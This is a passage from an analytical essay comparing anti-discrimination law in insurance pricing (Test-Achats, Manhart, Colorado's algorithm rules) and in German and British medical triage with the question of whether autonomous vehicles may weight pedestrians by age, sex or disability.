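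The court found that lawmakers who had adopted a unisex rule could not also allow permanent exceptions to it. This reasoning is narrower than the judgment's reputation suggests. The court did not dispute the insurers' statistics or hold that charging people by group averages is always unjust. Nor did it take up the broader argument of Juliane Kokott, the Advocate General who advised it, that insurers used sex as a convenient substitute for habits and living conditions that are harder to record.

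Schanze complains that the judges deleted the exception without examining the doubtful assumptions behind the rule. This is a largely fair criticism of the reasoning, although the Belgian court had asked only about the exception. Schanze also points out that national parliaments cannot reverse the result, because it rests on fundamental rights.

### How engine size can stand in for sex

The European Commission's *Guidelines on the application of Council Directive 2004/113/EC to insurance* (December 2011) explained that insurers may still collect data on customers' sex and use them to calculate reserves, buy reinsurance or target advertising, provided that individual prices do not differ as a result. Insurers may also consider sex when interpreting medical facts, since a family history of breast cancer, for example, affects a woman's health risk differently from a man's.

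Insurers may also use factors correlated with sex if these are "true risk factors in their own right". The Commission gives the example of engine size, which motor insurers may still use even if men drive more powerful cars. They may not use a driver's height or weight, presumably because it would mostly indicate the driver's sex.

A factor that truly affects risk can also partly stand in for sex. Suppose a driver's claims cost £400 a year, plus £200 if the driver is a man and £100 if the car has a large engine. Half the drivers are men and half are women, and 80 per cent of the men but only 20 per cent of the women have large engines. The insurer can include sex in its model, leave it out, or estimate its effect and then charge everyone the average of that effect.

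| Method | Man, large engine | Man, small engine | Woman, large engine | Woman, small engine | Average gap between men and women |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sex included | £700 | £600 | £500 | £400 | £260 |
| Sex deleted | £660 | £440 | £660 | £440 | £132 |
| Sex averaged out | £600 | £500 | £600 | £500 | £60 |

When sex is deleted from the pricing model, a large engine adds £220 to the premium but only £100 to the cost of claims. The other £120 arises because most people with large engines are men. A woman with a large engine pays £160 more than she costs, partly because she drives the kind of car that men usually drive. Averaging removes the extra £120, and the remaining £60 gap between men's and women's average premiums comes from engine size alone.

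Aseervatham and colleagues applied the same comparison to about 36,000 liability policies that a German insurer held in 2011, before the ban. Men aged 21 to 25 paid €129 a year more than comparable women, while women aged 71 to 75 paid about €37 more than comparable men. The researchers then calculated premiums under each way of removing sex. Deleting it and averaging it out gave almost identical premiums for most ages, but the results differed for the youngest and oldest drivers, and most of all for young women. Among drivers aged 21 to 25, the men's cars averaged 78 kilowatts and the women's 59, so an insurer could infer a fair amount about sex from engine power.

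Insurers have little commercial reason to choose averaging over deletion. Deleting sex hardly reduced the accuracy of the German model, because the other variables captured part of its effect, and adding combinations of variables would capture more. The Commission's guidelines do not specify a method, but averaging fits their wording better, since a factor priced "in its own right" should cost the customer only what that factor adds to claims.

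The same problem arises with ethnicity. *Insurers and regulators must stamp out discrimination in insurance pricing* (City, University of London, 2023) describes a study of a motor insurance portfolio, which found that standard models would charge young members of one minority ethnic group more than they would pay if ethnicity had no direct or indirect effect on prices. The researchers also propose averaging. As Bayes Business School notes, an insurer can do this only if it uses the protected characteristic in its calculations. Motor insurers normally know a customer's sex but not their ethnicity, so they face the same difficulty as a developer who wants to test a pedestrian detector for racial bias.

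Occupation is a more disputed factor. After the ban, a British premium index suggested that insurers were giving it more weight. In Actuarial Post's *Occupation not a proxy for gender in UK motor insurance*, the rating agency Fitch defends the practice on the grounds that a person's job is related to their driving habits, and cites a survey suggesting that insurers had not used occupation as a proxy for sex. But the survey dates from 2011, when insurers could still use sex openly and so had no need for a proxy.

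### What happened to premiums

The British Treasury had forecast that young women's premiums might rise by up to 25 per cent and men's might fall by 10 per cent. Canadian Underwriter's *Young female drivers in U.K. saw premiums rise 22%* (2013) reported that premiums for women aged 17 to 19 rose by 22 per cent in the first weeks, while those for men of the same age fell by 11 per cent. Uswitch (2013) reported that premiums rose by 50 per cent for women aged 17 and 18, from £1,307 to £1,965, but fell by 5 per cent for women in their fifties.

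The rise looks much smaller over a year. Newcastle University (2016) cites an analysis of seven million quotes up to November 2013, in which premiums fell by £146 overall. Premiums rose only for women aged 17 to 20, by £9. Because premiums were falling generally, young women may still have lost a discount they would otherwise have received. These figures also come from comparison websites with different customers, and are for quotes rather than purchases.

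HM Treasury's *The Use of Gender in Pricing Insurance Policies* (2019) concludes that no one can tell from final prices whether the ban on pricing by gender worked, because insurers have since found other ways to measure risk. One is telematics, which records how a customer drives and lets safer drivers pay less. The Treasury recommended keeping the ban, which remained in force after Britain left the EU.

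Men still receive higher quotes on average. In March 2011 the average comprehensive premium was £728 for men and £655 for women (Institute and Faculty of Actuaries, 2011). Which?'s *Mr, Mrs, Miss or Ms* reports that in early 2025 drivers who chose "Mr" on one comparison site received average quotes of £1,695, compared with £720 for "Ms". The sites attribute the difference to occupation, mileage, claims and convictions, which the averages do not adjust for. On a second site, however, 50-year-olds who chose "Miss" received higher quotes than those who chose "Mr".

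A gap between men's and women's average premiums does not prove a breach, because the rule requires an insurer to quote a man and a woman the same price only if everything else about them is the same. How much of the gap comes from proxies for sex is still uncertain.

### The American pension cases

More than 30 years before Test-Achats, the US Supreme Court rejected accurate statistics about sex as a justification for charging women more, though for a different reason. The Los Angeles water and power department required female employees to pay more into its pension fund than male employees, because women live longer on average and so collect more monthly payments. The plan covered 2,000 women and 10,000 men.

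Whether pricing annuities by sex treats women worse depends on whether one compares yearly payments or expected lifetime totals. Suppose a man and a woman each retire with £100,000, and that men live 16 more years on average and women 20. Ignoring interest, an insurer that prices by sex would pay him £6,250 a year and her £5,000, and both could expect £100,000 in total. If it used a single rate, it would pay each of them £5,556 a year, so he could expect about £89,000 in total and she about £111,000.

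In *City of Los Angeles v. Manhart* (1978), the U.S. Supreme Court held that requiring women to make higher pension contributions than men violated Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964, which forbids employers to discriminate against any individual because of sex. Women do live longer than men on average, but many die earlier than the average man, and those women had paid more for years they would never live. The court accepted that men would subsidise women if contributions were equal, but said that insurance always involves such subsidies, since healthy people pay for the sick and single workers help fund benefits for married workers' spouses.

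In *Arizona Governing Committee v. Norris* (1983), the court extended this to benefits. Arizona let its employees save for retirement through companies it had selected, all of which paid women a smaller monthly annuity than men for the same contributions. The court held the state responsible even though private companies had calculated the payments. The court did not order retroactive refunds in either case, partly to protect the pension funds.

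The objection to group statistics in Manhart is more general than the one in Test-Achats, but it applies to fewer transactions because Title VII binds employers. When Americans buy insurance for themselves, state law determines whether sex may affect the price. Schanze notes that in 2013 Montana was the only state with a ban on pricing by sex for all insurance products. California has banned it in car insurance since 2019.

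Europe's rules were almost the reverse, although the statistics were much the same as in the United States. In its guidelines, the European Commission took the view that Test-Achats did not affect occupational pensions, for which a separate directive allowed different benefits by sex if actuarial data justified them. A woman could therefore receive less than a man from a workplace pension in Europe but not in the United States. A young man could pay more than a young woman for car insurance in most American states but not in Europe.

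### Why insurers may still use age and disability

Under the Commission's guidelines, Test-Achats does not affect insurers' use of age or disability. No EU law required insurers to ignore these characteristics, because the general directives cover them only at work. The Commission's 2008 proposal to extend protection would also have let insurers use both. The Commission reasoned that a 30-year-old and a 70-year-old are not in comparable situations when they buy life insurance, so charging them different prices is not discrimination.

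The Council had made the same argument about men and women and lost. The outcomes differ because lawmakers had declared men and women comparable for the purposes of insurance but had not done the same for the young and the old. Statistics cannot explain the difference, since the risk of dying varies by sex as well as by age.

There are good reasons for that choice. Everyone who lives long enough pays the rates for each age, but most people never pay the rates for the other sex. Age also made a larger difference to the German premiums than sex did. In the model of Aseervatham and colleagues, drivers aged 31 to 35 paid €281 less than those aged 17 to 20, and drivers aged 86 to 90 paid €282 more. Public opinion is a less convincing explanation. The same article cites a survey in five European countries, including Britain, in which respondents found sex and age the two least acceptable factors.

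In Britain, Schedule 3 of the Equality Act contains separate exceptions for age and disability. A financial company may treat customers differently by age, but if it assesses their risk by age, it must rely on relevant information from a reasonable source. An insurer that treats a disabled person differently must meet the same standard, and the treatment must also be reasonable. An insurer could therefore charge more for a heart condition based on good medical data, but not because an employee assumed that wheelchair users have more accidents.

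The age exception is generous because the company does not have to pass the proportionality test that normally applies to direct age discrimination. German law is somewhat stricter. Its General Equal Treatment Act lets private insurers differentiate by age or disability only if they follow recognised principles of risk-based calculation, in particular an actuarial assessment that draws on statistics.

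Lawmakers can also limit a price difference without banning it. Under the US Affordable Care Act, insurers that sell individual health plans may not price them by sex or health. They may charge older adults more, but at most three times as much as younger adults.

### Laws on insurers' algorithms

Colorado's Senate Bill 21-169, passed in 2021, prohibits insurers from discriminating unfairly through models that use external consumer data, such as credit scores, social media habits or purchasing records. It covers discrimination by race, colour, national or ethnic origin, religion, sex, sexual orientation, disability, gender identity or gender expression, but not by age.

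Under Colorado law, an insurer discriminates unfairly if it uses data or a model that correlates with a listed characteristic, this use leads to a disproportionately negative outcome for the group, and that outcome exceeds what the underlying insurance practice, including losses and costs, reasonably supports. An insurer whose model charged a group 20 per cent more when its claims were only 12 per cent higher would probably break the law, but a 12 per cent surcharge probably would not. Colorado therefore allows accurate price differences of the kind that EU law forbids for sex. In this respect its law resembles Sargeant and Magnusson's proposal to separate real differences between groups from modelling errors.

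The first regulation under the law took effect for life insurers in November 2023. It makes the board responsible for overseeing the models and requires the insurer to keep an inventory of them, document how it tests them for unfair discrimination, and report to the state. In October 2025, an amended version extended these duties to private car insurance and health plans. In a separate 2023 draft, the state proposed that life insurers estimate applicants' race from their names and addresses, and investigate if approval rates differed between racial groups by at least five percentage points. Insurers would not have to ask applicants their race, but the estimates will be wrong for many individuals, so the method is suitable only for comparing groups.

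The EU's AI Act classifies AI systems as high-risk if they assess risks or set prices for individuals in life and health insurance. Providers must check the training data for bias and design the systems so that people can oversee them. Before using such a system, an insurer must assess how it could affect people's fundamental rights. The 2026 amendments postponed these duties to 2027. The Act does not specify which facts an insurer may use, and its high-risk list does not include motor insurance, where most of the dispute over pricing by sex took place.

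### What carries over to cars

Insurers used sex only to predict claims, without asserting that men's lives or money mattered less. Sex was therefore part of what Sargeant and Magnusson call the prediction model. Test-Achats shows that European law can forbid that use too. A developer who uses sex only to predict injuries, and assigns no value weights, is in much the same position as the insurers.

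The EU vehicle regulation's ban on weighting resembles Article 5(1) and has no exemption for accurate statistics. If the EU added a permanent exemption, a challenger could cite Test-Achats to argue that the exemption undermined the ban's purpose. The argument might extend to age, because the vehicle rule covers all personal characteristics, whereas the insurance rule covered only sex. In that case, it would help a carmaker little to point out that insurers may still set premiums by age.

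The comparison fails in an important respect. Pooling premiums helps the high-risk group, whose members pay less than they cost to insure, whereas pooling harm estimates, as the Munich planner does, hurts the group at higher risk of injury. Someone who supports unisex premiums out of solidarity with the worse-off could therefore consistently want a car to take frailty into account.

In liability insurance, the customer's characteristics also predict the harm that the customer will do to others. Schanze draws on the legal scholar Guido Calabresi, who wanted accident costs to fall on the activities that cause them. A young man charged more to insure a fast car may buy a slower one. A self-driving car that treats an 80-year-old pedestrian differently is responding to an injury she might suffer, and she can't change her age in response.

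A financial loss is easier to share than an injury. A pooled premium costs each low-risk driver in the first example £200, and the state could return it through a tax credit if it thought the burden unfair. In a dilemma, the whole loss falls on one person, who may die. Routine driving is closer to insurance, because it spreads small risks over many people. If a fleet exposed every man in a city to an extra one-in-a-million chance of death each year, an economist who valued preventing a death at £2 million would put the cost at £2 per man per year. That is far less than the surcharge young men once paid for insurance, but the men would get nothing in return and would not know about the added risk.

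Unlike pedestrians, insurance customers have a contract and can see the price, correct a mistake about their age and go to another company. The car has to estimate a pedestrian's age from an image. Adverse selection also does not justify a developer's weighting people by age, because pedestrians cannot leave the pool if they dislike how the car treats them.

Competition also gives insurers a reason to consider age that carmakers lack. If only one insurer ignored age, it would attract the customers with the highest claims and lose the others to rivals. A carmaker that ignored pedestrians' ages would not lose customers this way, because pedestrians do not choose which cars drive past them. It might lose buyers if rivals offered to protect passengers by putting pedestrians at greater risk. But an approval rule that binds every manufacturer prevents that, just as the unisex rule stopped insurers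 from competing for low-risk women.

Insurers responded to the ban partly by measuring behaviour. A telematics device can record months of braking and cornering, which reveals more about a driver than the driver's sex does. A car can similarly use a pedestrian's speed and direction to predict where they will go, but it cannot assess frailty this way. Two people who walk at the same pace may have very different chances of surviving the same collision, and the car usually has only a few seconds to observe them.

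## Medical triage and the German Constitutional Court

When a hospital runs short of intensive-care beds, doctors must decide which patients get them, a process called triage. They can examine patients, read their records and consult colleagues, while a car has only a second or two to judge how well a pedestrian would survive a collision. Germany's Federal Constitutional Court has ruled on triage twice since the Covid-19 pandemic began. It accepted predictions of whether treatment will work, but saw a danger in criteria that would rank patients by how long they have left to live.

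### The complaint and the decision of 2021

Nine people complained to the court in 2020 that parliament had failed to protect them. The court admitted the complaint of eight of them, who had physical impairments and relied on other people's help. They feared that in a shortage doctors would treat their impairments as additional illnesses or as frailty, conclude that treatment would probably fail, and give the bed to somebody else. No hospital had turned them away. In July 2020 the court refused an urgent order because hospitals were not about to run out of beds.

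The Federal Constitutional Court's *Risks of disadvantages for persons with disabilities in triage situations* (order of 16 December 2021) was decided in favour of the disabled complainants. The court held that the ban on disability discrimination in Article 3(3) of the Basic Law also obliges the state to protect disabled people against discrimination by others, including hospitals. Parliament normally has wide discretion over how and when to provide this protection, but it must act where lives are at stake and the people in danger cannot protect themselves. It had breached this duty because it had passed no law on triage.

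Expert bodies told the court that medical staff often misjudge disabled people's quality of life, and that hospital staff work under heavy time pressure. This evidence concerned a risk rather than past cases, so the decision establishes only that the law would not reliably have stopped German doctors from discriminating, not that they had done so. The court let parliament choose the remedy, such as fixed criteria, a second doctor's agreement, written records or better training.

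### Surviving the illness and living long afterwards

Because there was no statute, many hospitals relied on recommendations from DIVI, the German association for intensive care and emergency medicine. These recommendations gave priority to the patients most likely to survive their current illness if they received intensive care. The court accepted this criterion because it does not involve "appraising the worth of a human life".

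The court considered long-term survival a dangerous criterion because people whose disability shortens their life, or whose doctors merely assume it does, would regularly lose out to other patients. Suppose one patient has a muscle disease, a 70 per cent chance of surviving the current illness, and about 10 years to live after that. Another has no disability, a 60 per cent chance of surviving, and about 40 years to live. The first patient would get the bed under the criterion the court accepted, which is the chance of surviving the current illness, but the second would get it if doctors compared expected years of life, which are 7 for the first patient and 24 for the second.

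DIVI had expressly ruled out disability as a reason for giving a patient lower priority. The court still found DIVI's text risky because it listed severe additional illnesses and frailty as signs of poor prospects without making it clear enough that only survival of the current illness mattered. An additional illness may count if it lowers the patient's chance of surviving the current one. The court did not object to frailty scales as such, since they can make urgent decisions faster and more consistent. But many disabled people need help in daily life, and a scale that treats such help as a sign of frailty will rate them as frailer than they are.

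The court cited its judgment on hijacked aircraft and repeated that human dignity forbids weighing one life against another. It added that parliament may still set criteria for allocating scarce treatment. Comparing two patients' chances of survival is therefore not a forbidden weighing of lives, although the court explained this only briefly.

### The statute of 2022 and the decision of 2025

Parliament responded in December 2022 by adding section 5c to the Infection Protection Act. According to the Library of Congress' *Germany* (2025), the section allowed doctors to consider only a patient's current and short-term probability of survival, and required them to disregard disability, age and degree of frailty. Two doctors with intensive-care experience had to examine the patients independently and agree. The section also banned "ex-post triage", in which doctors take a bed or ventilator from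 one patient to give it to another. It applied only to shortages caused at least partly by an infectious disease.

Fourteen doctors, together with the doctors' union Marburger Bund, challenged section 5c as an unacceptable restriction on their professional freedom. The court declared it void in an order dated 23 September 2025 and published that November. Article 12(1) of the Basic Law protects doctors' freedom to practise their profession, and only a law that parliament had the power to make can restrict that freedom. The Basic Law leaves any subject it does not assign to the federation to the 16 states. The federal parliament may legislate against infectious diseases, but the court saw section 5c as a rule for coping with a pandemic's consequences, which fell outside that power. Two of the eight judges dissented.

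The court did not rule on the content of section 5c, so its decision leaves open whether a ban on considering age or on ex-post triage is lawful. Its 2021 decision still obliges lawmakers to protect disabled people. Germany has no statute on how doctors may allocate intensive-care beds, although it has one on how driverless cars may choose between lives. For now, doctors have DIVI's non-binding recommendations and general discrimination law, which the court in 2021 considered too unclear to give effective protection.

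Wahlen's *Triage-Regelungen des Infektionsschutzgesetzes für verfassungswidrig erklärt* (2025) is a parliamentary question from a Green politician. In its reply, the Berlin government concluded that the states must now legislate and should all adopt the same rules. According to the Gesundheitsministerkonferenz's *Öffentliche Ergebnisniederschrift* (2026), the state health ministers agreed in June 2026 that a statute is necessary. They also decided to commission a legal opinion to propose wording and examine whether the states can act or whether a federal law is needed after all.

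### Frailty scores in British guidance

Britain ran into the problem with frailty scores within days. The National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE) advises the health service in England. The original version of its *COVID-19 rapid guideline* (2020), dated 20 March, told hospitals to "assess all adults for frailty, irrespective of age and COVID-19 status" using the Clinical Frailty Scale, which runs from 1 (very fit) to 9 (terminally ill). For patients scoring below about 5, staff were to involve the critical care team if the patient was likely to benefit and wanted treatment. For those scoring 5 or above, staff were to involve the team if the benefit was uncertain and they needed advice.

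A high score did not automatically exclude anyone. But people who depend on others for personal care score 7 on the scale, so a healthy 30-year-old with cerebral palsy could score 7 even if she had a good chance of surviving pneumonia. On 23 March, the National Autistic Society emailed NICE's director of guidelines, Chrisp (2020), to object to applying the scale to "all adults".

Two days later NICE amended the guideline to say that the scale "should not be used in younger people, people with stable long-term disabilities", learning disabilities or autism, and to recommend an individual assessment instead. Mencap (2020), a charity for people with learning disabilities, gives the age limit as 65. In the passage on admission to critical care, NICE also replaced "the CFS score suggests" with "the assessment suggests", so that staff would not rely on the score alone.

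The amendment reduced the risk of disability discrimination by making age relevant. The first version scored every adult, whereas the second scores a 70-year-old but not a 40-year-old. That is defensible if the scale predicts survival well only in older people, for whom it was developed. The guideline also allowed quality of life to count, but left the judgement to patients. Doctors were to consider how likely patients were to recover to an outcome "acceptable to them". This is quite different from a doctor deciding on a patient's behalf that life in a wheelchair is not worth saving.

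### The American rule on measures of value

In May 2024 the US Department of Health and Human Services issued a rule under section 504 of the Rehabilitation Act, which forbids disability discrimination by organisations that receive federal money, including nearly all hospitals. Under the rule, these organisations may not deny or limit treatment by using a measure that "discounts the value of life extension on the basis of disability", or refuse treatment because they believe a disabled person's life has less value.

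The main target is one use of the quality-adjusted life year, which multiplies each year of life by a number representing the patient's health. Suppose a drug costs $400,000 and adds ten years of life, and an insurer pays up to $50,000 per adjusted year. For a patient in full health, the ten years are worth $500,000, so the insurer pays for the drug. If a year in a wheelchair counts as 0.6, the same ten years are worth $300,000 for a patient who uses one, so the insurer refuses. The 0.6 is a value weight because the drug works equally well for both patients.

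This provision is narrower than the German court's reasoning. It forbids valuing a year of a disabled patient's life below a year of a nondisabled patient's, but does not by itself forbid ranking patients by how many years they are expected to live. A disabled patient expected to live 10 years could therefore still lose treatment to a patient expected to live 40. To challenge that decision, she would have to rely on another part of the rule, which restricts criteria that tend to screen out disabled people.

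The rule took effect in July 2024. Texas and 16 other states sued that September to overturn it, mainly over how it treats gender dysphoria and care outside institutions. In December 2025 the department proposed to change how the rule treats gender dysphoria, but not the provision on measures of value, which was still in force in early 2026.

### The fair innings argument

The philosopher John Harris set out the fair innings argument in *The Value of Life* (1985). Everyone who dies loses something, but someone who dies at 25 has also missed most of the years other people get, while someone who dies at 80 has had a full share. Under this argument, a hospital that can save only one of them should save the younger.

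The fair innings principle differs from saving the most years because it is based on the years a person has already lived. Suppose three patients need one bed.

| Patient | Age | Chance of surviving the illness | Years expected afterwards | Expected years gained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, whose disability shortens life | 30 | 60% | 8 | 4.8 |
| B | 45 | 65% | 35 | 22.8 |
| C | 75 | 80% | 12 | 9.6 |

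The German court's criterion favours C, counting expected years favours B, and the fair innings principle, which gives priority to whoever has lived least, favours A. Fair innings can therefore help disabled people whose lives are short, while counting expected years works against them.

Harris took seriously the argument that a 75-year-old who wants to live has as much to lose as a 30-year-old, because both would lose the rest of their lives. Neither knows how long that will be, and on this argument its length does not determine how much they value it.

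Critics also object that any cut-off is arbitrary. If a full innings is 70 years, a patient of 69 has a much stronger claim than one of 71. The health economist Alan Williams instead proposed weights that change gradually with age. These avoid the sudden drop, but they also rank a 30-year-old above a 35-year-old, where few people would see any unfairness to correct. Williams also accepted that equalising lifespans between the sexes would mean favouring men, because women live longer on average. Sex discrimination law would be unlikely to allow this.

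Age is also a crude measure of how much someone has had from life. A man of 70 who spent three decades in an institution may have had less than a woman of 50. To measure this directly, the hospital would have to judge how good each patient's life has been, which is even more intrusive than asking for a date of birth.

The fair innings argument does not claim that old people are worth less. But it is not based on how well treatment will work, so the court's reason for accepting survival chances does not support it. Section 5c excluded it by ruling out age. Under a proportionality test, a hospital could most easily defend it as a tie-breaker between patients with the same chance of survival. The Dutch function went much further than the argument requires by letting age outweigh the difference between an injury and a death.

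### When disability or age lowers the chance of success

Predicting survival and valuing a life are easy to separate when a disability has no effect on the illness. If paralysis of the legs does not change a patient's chance of surviving pneumonia, a doctor who lowers the estimate because of it has made an error. The two are harder to separate when the disability does lower the chance of survival, as a muscle disease that weakens breathing may. A patient denied a bed because of that lower chance has lost it because of her disability, even though nobody values her life less.

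The court accepts this result, presumably because the alternative is to let more people die. The number of additional deaths depends on how much the patients' chances of survival differ. The table assumes 100 shortages, each with one bed, one disabled patient and one non-disabled patient, and that whoever does not get the bed dies.

| Chance of survival, non-disabled and disabled patient | Survivors if the better chance wins | Survivors with a lottery |
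|---|---|---|
| 80% and 20% | 80 | 50 |
| 60% and 40% | 60 | 50 |
| 52% and 48% | 52 | 50 |

If beds always go to the patients with the better chance of survival, no disabled patient gets one in any row, while a lottery gives disabled patients about half the beds. In the first row, 30 more patients die under the lottery, which is very hard to justify. In the last row, two more die, and the four-point gap between the groups' chances is probably smaller than the error in the doctors' estimates. If stereotypes had led the doctors to rate the disabled patients eight points too low, those patients would have had the better chance, at 56 per cent.

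Three Protestant hospital and welfare associations, DD, DEKV and BeB (2022), proposed a middle course while the government was drafting section 5c. Hospitals should choose by survival chances only when the difference is particularly large, and otherwise treat whoever came first or choose at random. The German Disability Council's *Positionspapier des Deutschen Behindertenrats zur Umsetzung der Triage-Beschlüsse des Bundesverfassungsgerichts* (April 2026) goes further. Doctors would ask only whether each patient has a real chance of survival, and could not rank those who do. That protects disabled patients better, but in the first row it would treat survival chances of 20 per cent and 80 per cent as equal. The Protestant proposal seems the better compromise, though someone would have to decide how large a difference must be.

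The distinction also depends on the period the prediction covers. A patient with advanced heart disease might have a 70 per cent chance of leaving hospital alive but only a 40 per cent chance of living another year. The longer the period, the more an estimate of whether treatment will work becomes an estimate of life expectancy. Section 5c did not define "short-term" as a specific number of days.

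Age raises a similar difficulty because it predicts survival in intensive care. APACHE II, a widely used score for how ill a patient is, adds six points for patients aged 75 or over. Section 5c allowed doctors to estimate survival but told them to disregard age, so on a strict reading they could not have used those points, though they could still have considered an old patient's failing kidneys. Considering organ function is fairer where doctors have time for tests, because it relies on the patient's own condition rather than the average for her age.

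### How triage differs from a vehicle's choice

A developer might cite the 2021 decision to defend software that predicts injuries from age or disability, since the court did not regard a survival estimate as a judgement of worth. But taking frailty into account disadvantages frail patients in triage and protects frail pedestrians. A frail patient is less likely to survive with treatment, so a hospital trying to save the most lives gives the bed to someone else. A frail pedestrian is more likely to die if hit, so a car programmed to save the most lives steers away from her.

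Triage also differs from a swerve in the duties involved. When a doctor can treat only one of two patients, both are already in danger from their illness, and she fails to rescue the other but does not make him ill. Most German criminal lawyers think she may lawfully choose either patient if their needs are equally urgent. A car that swerves towards someone on the pavement creates a new danger. Ex-post triage is the medical choice most like a swerve, because the doctor takes away treatment that is keeping a patient alive. The difference between triage and driving is smaller when a skidding car already endangers everyone in front of it and can change only whom it hits.

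Doctors also know who their patients are and can ask them what they want. Some patients decline intensive care, whereas a pedestrian has no chance to say whether she would accept a risk to spare someone else. A doctor's estimate draws on blood tests and a medical history rather than a camera image of someone's hair and gait, though it may be wrong.

Hospitals usually have time to check a triage decision before it takes effect. A second doctor can disagree, and the Disability Council wants hospitals to appoint representatives who would challenge assumptions about disabled patients. Nobody can review a car's decision in the last half-second before a crash, but a regulator can test its software months earlier on thousands of simulated pairs of pedestrians. A hospital that used software to estimate survival could test it by changing only the disability in a patient's record and checking whether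 the estimate changed, and a doctor would still have time to overrule the result.
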